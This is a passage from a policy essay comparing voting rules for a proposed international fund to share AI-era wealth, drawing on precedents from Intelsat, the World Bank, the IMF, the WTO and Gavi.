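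### A leading state, a lagging state and a citizen

| Judge | Contribution fund | Two-group fund | Population fund | Formula fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-leading state | Accepts (E) | Accepts for small sums (E) | Refuses (E) | Might accept if the charter caps its dues (R) |
| AI-lagging state | Joins without much hope of more votes (E) | Likes it, but waits for the money (E) | Likes the votes, doubts the money (R) | Likes it if it has many people (R) |
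| Citizen of a badly governed recipient | Some checks, but favours for friendly rulers (E) | Her government helps to write the checks (R) | Her ruler votes for her (R) | Sure of a share, but her ruler receives it (E) |

The best evidence for the top left cell is that the United States has stayed in the World Bank and the IMF, though its votes there may not be the reason.

The formula fund would face opposition in Washington that no veto would fix. China would pay in $1 billion a year and get back about $1.7 billion because it has 17 per cent of the world's people, while the United States would pay in $1.5 billion and get back about $0.4 billion. An American senator could easily defeat the fund by pointing this out. The founders could exclude countries above some level of income per head, which would keep most of the money for poor countries, but China would then have much less reason to join.

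Lagging states would also disagree among themselves. Tuvalu would get only about $12,000 a year from the formula fund. It would do far better in the population fund, where its vote would equal India's in the count of states.

The choice among the four designs matters less than it appears to for people whose governments steal. Ugandan schools received 13 per cent of the money they were owed because of problems in the district offices. A citizen whose government steals would gain more from published transfers, and from a rule that sends the money through another channel when auditors find large-scale theft, than from any change in her government's votes. The contribution fund may be the most likely to insist on such rules, because taxpayers in the contributing countries demand them, but a ruler useful to the largest contributor could expect an exemption.

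### Votes that adjust automatically

The contribution fund fails in two of the cases because nobody can move votes without the consent of the member that would lose them. Intelsat, the satellite body, avoided this problem. Under its permanent agreements of 1971, it recalculated every member's share on 1 March each year, without a vote, from what that member had paid to use the satellites over the previous six months.

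Members also settled up in cash. If the system was worth $400 million and a member's share fell from 30 to 25 per cent, the members whose shares had grown paid it $20 million. A member that couldn't afford a larger share could ask for a smaller one, provided others would take up the difference.

By 1996 the American share of Intelsat had fallen to 19 per cent, still the largest, according to Congress's audit office (GAO 1996). The American share of Inmarsat, a similar body for ships, was 23 per cent. Intelsat's adjustment rule has the strongest record of any, but adjustment was easier there because a member whose share shrank got capital back and had to invest less the following year. A fund that gives its money away has no capital to return, though it could lower the member's dues.

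An automatic rule also has to specify the period it measures. Intelsat's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), a paper from the negotiations, treats the interval between adjustments as a separate question. Suppose the United States stops paying into the contribution fund after ten years and everyone else carries on. If votes follow all the money that members have ever paid in, as in one of the Global Environment Facility's two counts, the United States keeps more than 15 per cent of the votes, and so its veto, for another 14 years. If votes follow the last three years' payments, it has 22 per cent after one missed year and 12.5 per cent after two, so it would lose the veto if Congress failed to pass a budget two years in a row.

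The two-group fund could use a similar rule for seats. A state would sit with the contributors whenever its share of contributions exceeded its share of the world's population. China, with 20 per cent of contributions and 17 per cent of the population, would narrowly qualify. India would join the contributors once it paid more than about 18 per cent of the total, without anyone having to classify it as rich.

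Guaranteed votes for small states need the same care. The World Bank's founders gave each member 250 basic votes, and this number stayed fixed as the Bank issued more shares. Vestergaard and Wade report that basic votes shrank from more than 10 per cent of the total to 2.8 per cent before members began to correct this in 2008. If all other votes grew a hundredfold, a fixed number of basic votes that started at 10 per cent of the total would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The IMF now sets its basic votes as a percentage of the total, and they still help members with small quotas a little. Yaregal (2026) notes in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* that Ethiopia has 0.06 per cent of quotas and 0.09 per cent of votes.

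### Reviews and expiry dates

Founders who can't agree on an automatic rule usually promise to review the matter later. The World Bank has had to review its shareholding every five years since 2010. The 2010 reform brought the total shift in votes to developing and transition countries since 2008 to 4.59 percentage points, but low-income countries lost part of their earlier gains in the reform's second phase. The 2020 and 2025 reviews led to no realignment of shares. According to the Development Committee, the Bank's directors held 16 sessions on the 2025 review in 14 months. The Committee also points out that a review need not lead to realignment.

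The IMF's reviews have produced agreements that members then did not carry out. By 29 October 2025, 132 of the 191 members had consented to the 50 per cent quota increase agreed in 2023 (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025)), but it takes effect only if members holding 85 per cent of quotas consent. When the IMF extended the deadline for consent in May 2026, it also extended the deadline for the fourteenth review's increase, which members agreed in 2010. In its statement to the Development Committee (2026), the United States insists that any realignment of quotas between members must rest on a new formula, which members have yet to agree.

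A weak expiry date does very little. When Intelsat became a private company in July 2001 (GAO 2004), governments kept a small body called ITSO to make sure that the company went on serving poor and remote countries. ITSO's treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, was to last at least twelve years, so its members could have voted to end it in July 2013. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) shows it still at work twelve years later and hoping for a closer relationship with Intelsat's new owner. ITSO may well deserve to exist, but the clause didn't require anyone to show that it does.

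Intelsat's interim agreements led to a real renegotiation, but its partners were buying more and more of the service, which gave them bargaining power. Lagging states in an AI fund might have none, so the formula fund's recipients would be unwise to accept an expiry date.

Drafters would do better to ask what happens if the members can't agree by the deadline. At the IMF and the World Bank the old shares stay, so members who like them only have to wait. The World Trade Organization reversed this default for trade disputes. As Forethought notes, members automatically adopt a final ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The contribution fund could likewise recalculate its votes every five years from recent payments unless both leading and lagging states voted to keep the old ones. The United States eventually got around the trade rule by blocking the appointment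 of appeal judges, so a careful charter would also say what happens if a member blocks appointments.

### Caps on one member's votes

Under Forethought's plan, the United States holds 52 per cent of the vote. If the plan adopted Intelsat's 40 per cent cap, with any excess shared equally among the other governors, the United States would need a partner for every ordinary decision.

The cap alone would not have removed an American veto at Intelsat, because the other members' 60 per cent fell short of the two thirds needed for a decision. Once the American share had fallen to a quarter, the cap no longer limited it, so the cap's record offers little evidence of how a member would behave if it were paying for votes it couldn't cast.

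The contribution fund would have to cap each member's votes at 15 per cent to end single-member vetoes. The United States would lose 15 percentage points and China 5. Sharing those 20 points equally among the other 191 members would raise the recipients' combined share from 12 per cent of the votes to almost 28, enough to block rule changes if they voted together. The cap would be an efficient way to help recipients, but the United States would object because it would be paying 30 per cent of the contributions for 15 per cent of the votes.

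### Different majorities for different decisions

The population fund's main weakness is that the same majority can make every decision. The Global Justice Project suggests a higher threshold of 60 per cent of states with 70 per cent of people for its charter. If spending the capital or raising the levy required that threshold, the rich democracies and China could together block either one. The United States still could not do so alone, so the levy would probably need a ceiling in the charter as well.

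Many bodies sort their decisions in this way. At the World Bank's guarantee arm, a special majority requires two thirds of the votes, from members with at least 55 per cent of the shares (Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985)). In the EU, the required share of states rises from 55 to 72 per cent when a proposal doesn't come from the Commission, the EU's executive. An AI fund could copy the EU rule by making it easier to pass a budget that independent staff drafted than one that a bloc of members wrote for itself.

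Someone then has to decide which category a proposal belongs in. At Intelsat the chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural, and two thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule him. Without such a rule, members would argue that spending the capital was an ordinary budget matter.

Intelsat had a safeguard against rapid growth too. Its capital could not exceed $500 million, and the board could raise this limit by only a tenth. A larger increase needed approval at a meeting of all members, each with one vote. An AI fund whose income grew a hundredfold would hit such a ceiling within a few years, and members could then reconsider rules they had written for a much smaller fund. But a ceiling also lets contributors stop the growth, so recipients should ask that the extra money go into the capital until members decide, rather than back to the contributors.

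### Ties and seats for non-state groups

The two-group fund needs a rule for when the groups disagree and neither gives way. Intelsat's interim rules prevented deadlock by letting one side win. After 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 points from other members, instead of 12.5, to approve budgets, contracts and launches, and it could get those without any European support.

Continuing last year's budget favours whoever did well last year, though it seems more neutral. A better fallback might be to pay out the disputed money per person, as the formula fund does. Each group would then know what it would get from a deadlock, and the groups could still agree on something they preferred. Recipients with small populations would push hardest for a deal, while India might be content with a deadlock. No fund has tried this, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

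Seats for non-state groups are another way to break ties. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, has five board seats for donor governments, five for developing countries, and others for civil society, vaccine makers and researchers. It decides by simple majority when consensus fails, so these other members can settle a dispute between the governments. Non-state members of the Global Fund's board can't do this because they vote inside the donor and recipient groups.

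Such seats may also help a fund's reputation. Forethought summarises a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations. The delegates thought a body was more legitimate when it gave outside groups access, and worse at solving problems when it decided by consensus. These are diplomats' opinions of their own organisations, so they are weak evidence about results.

A non-state seat could give citizens of a badly governed country their only representative on the board whom their ruler didn't choose. It would help them only if the ruler couldn't control who filled it, and governments can set up charities that support them. The organisations would therefore have to choose their own representative, and the fund would have to check that they were founded before the seat was created. Even then, three or four such members could not outvote twenty governments, but they could question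 a minister who had to answer, and publish the replies.
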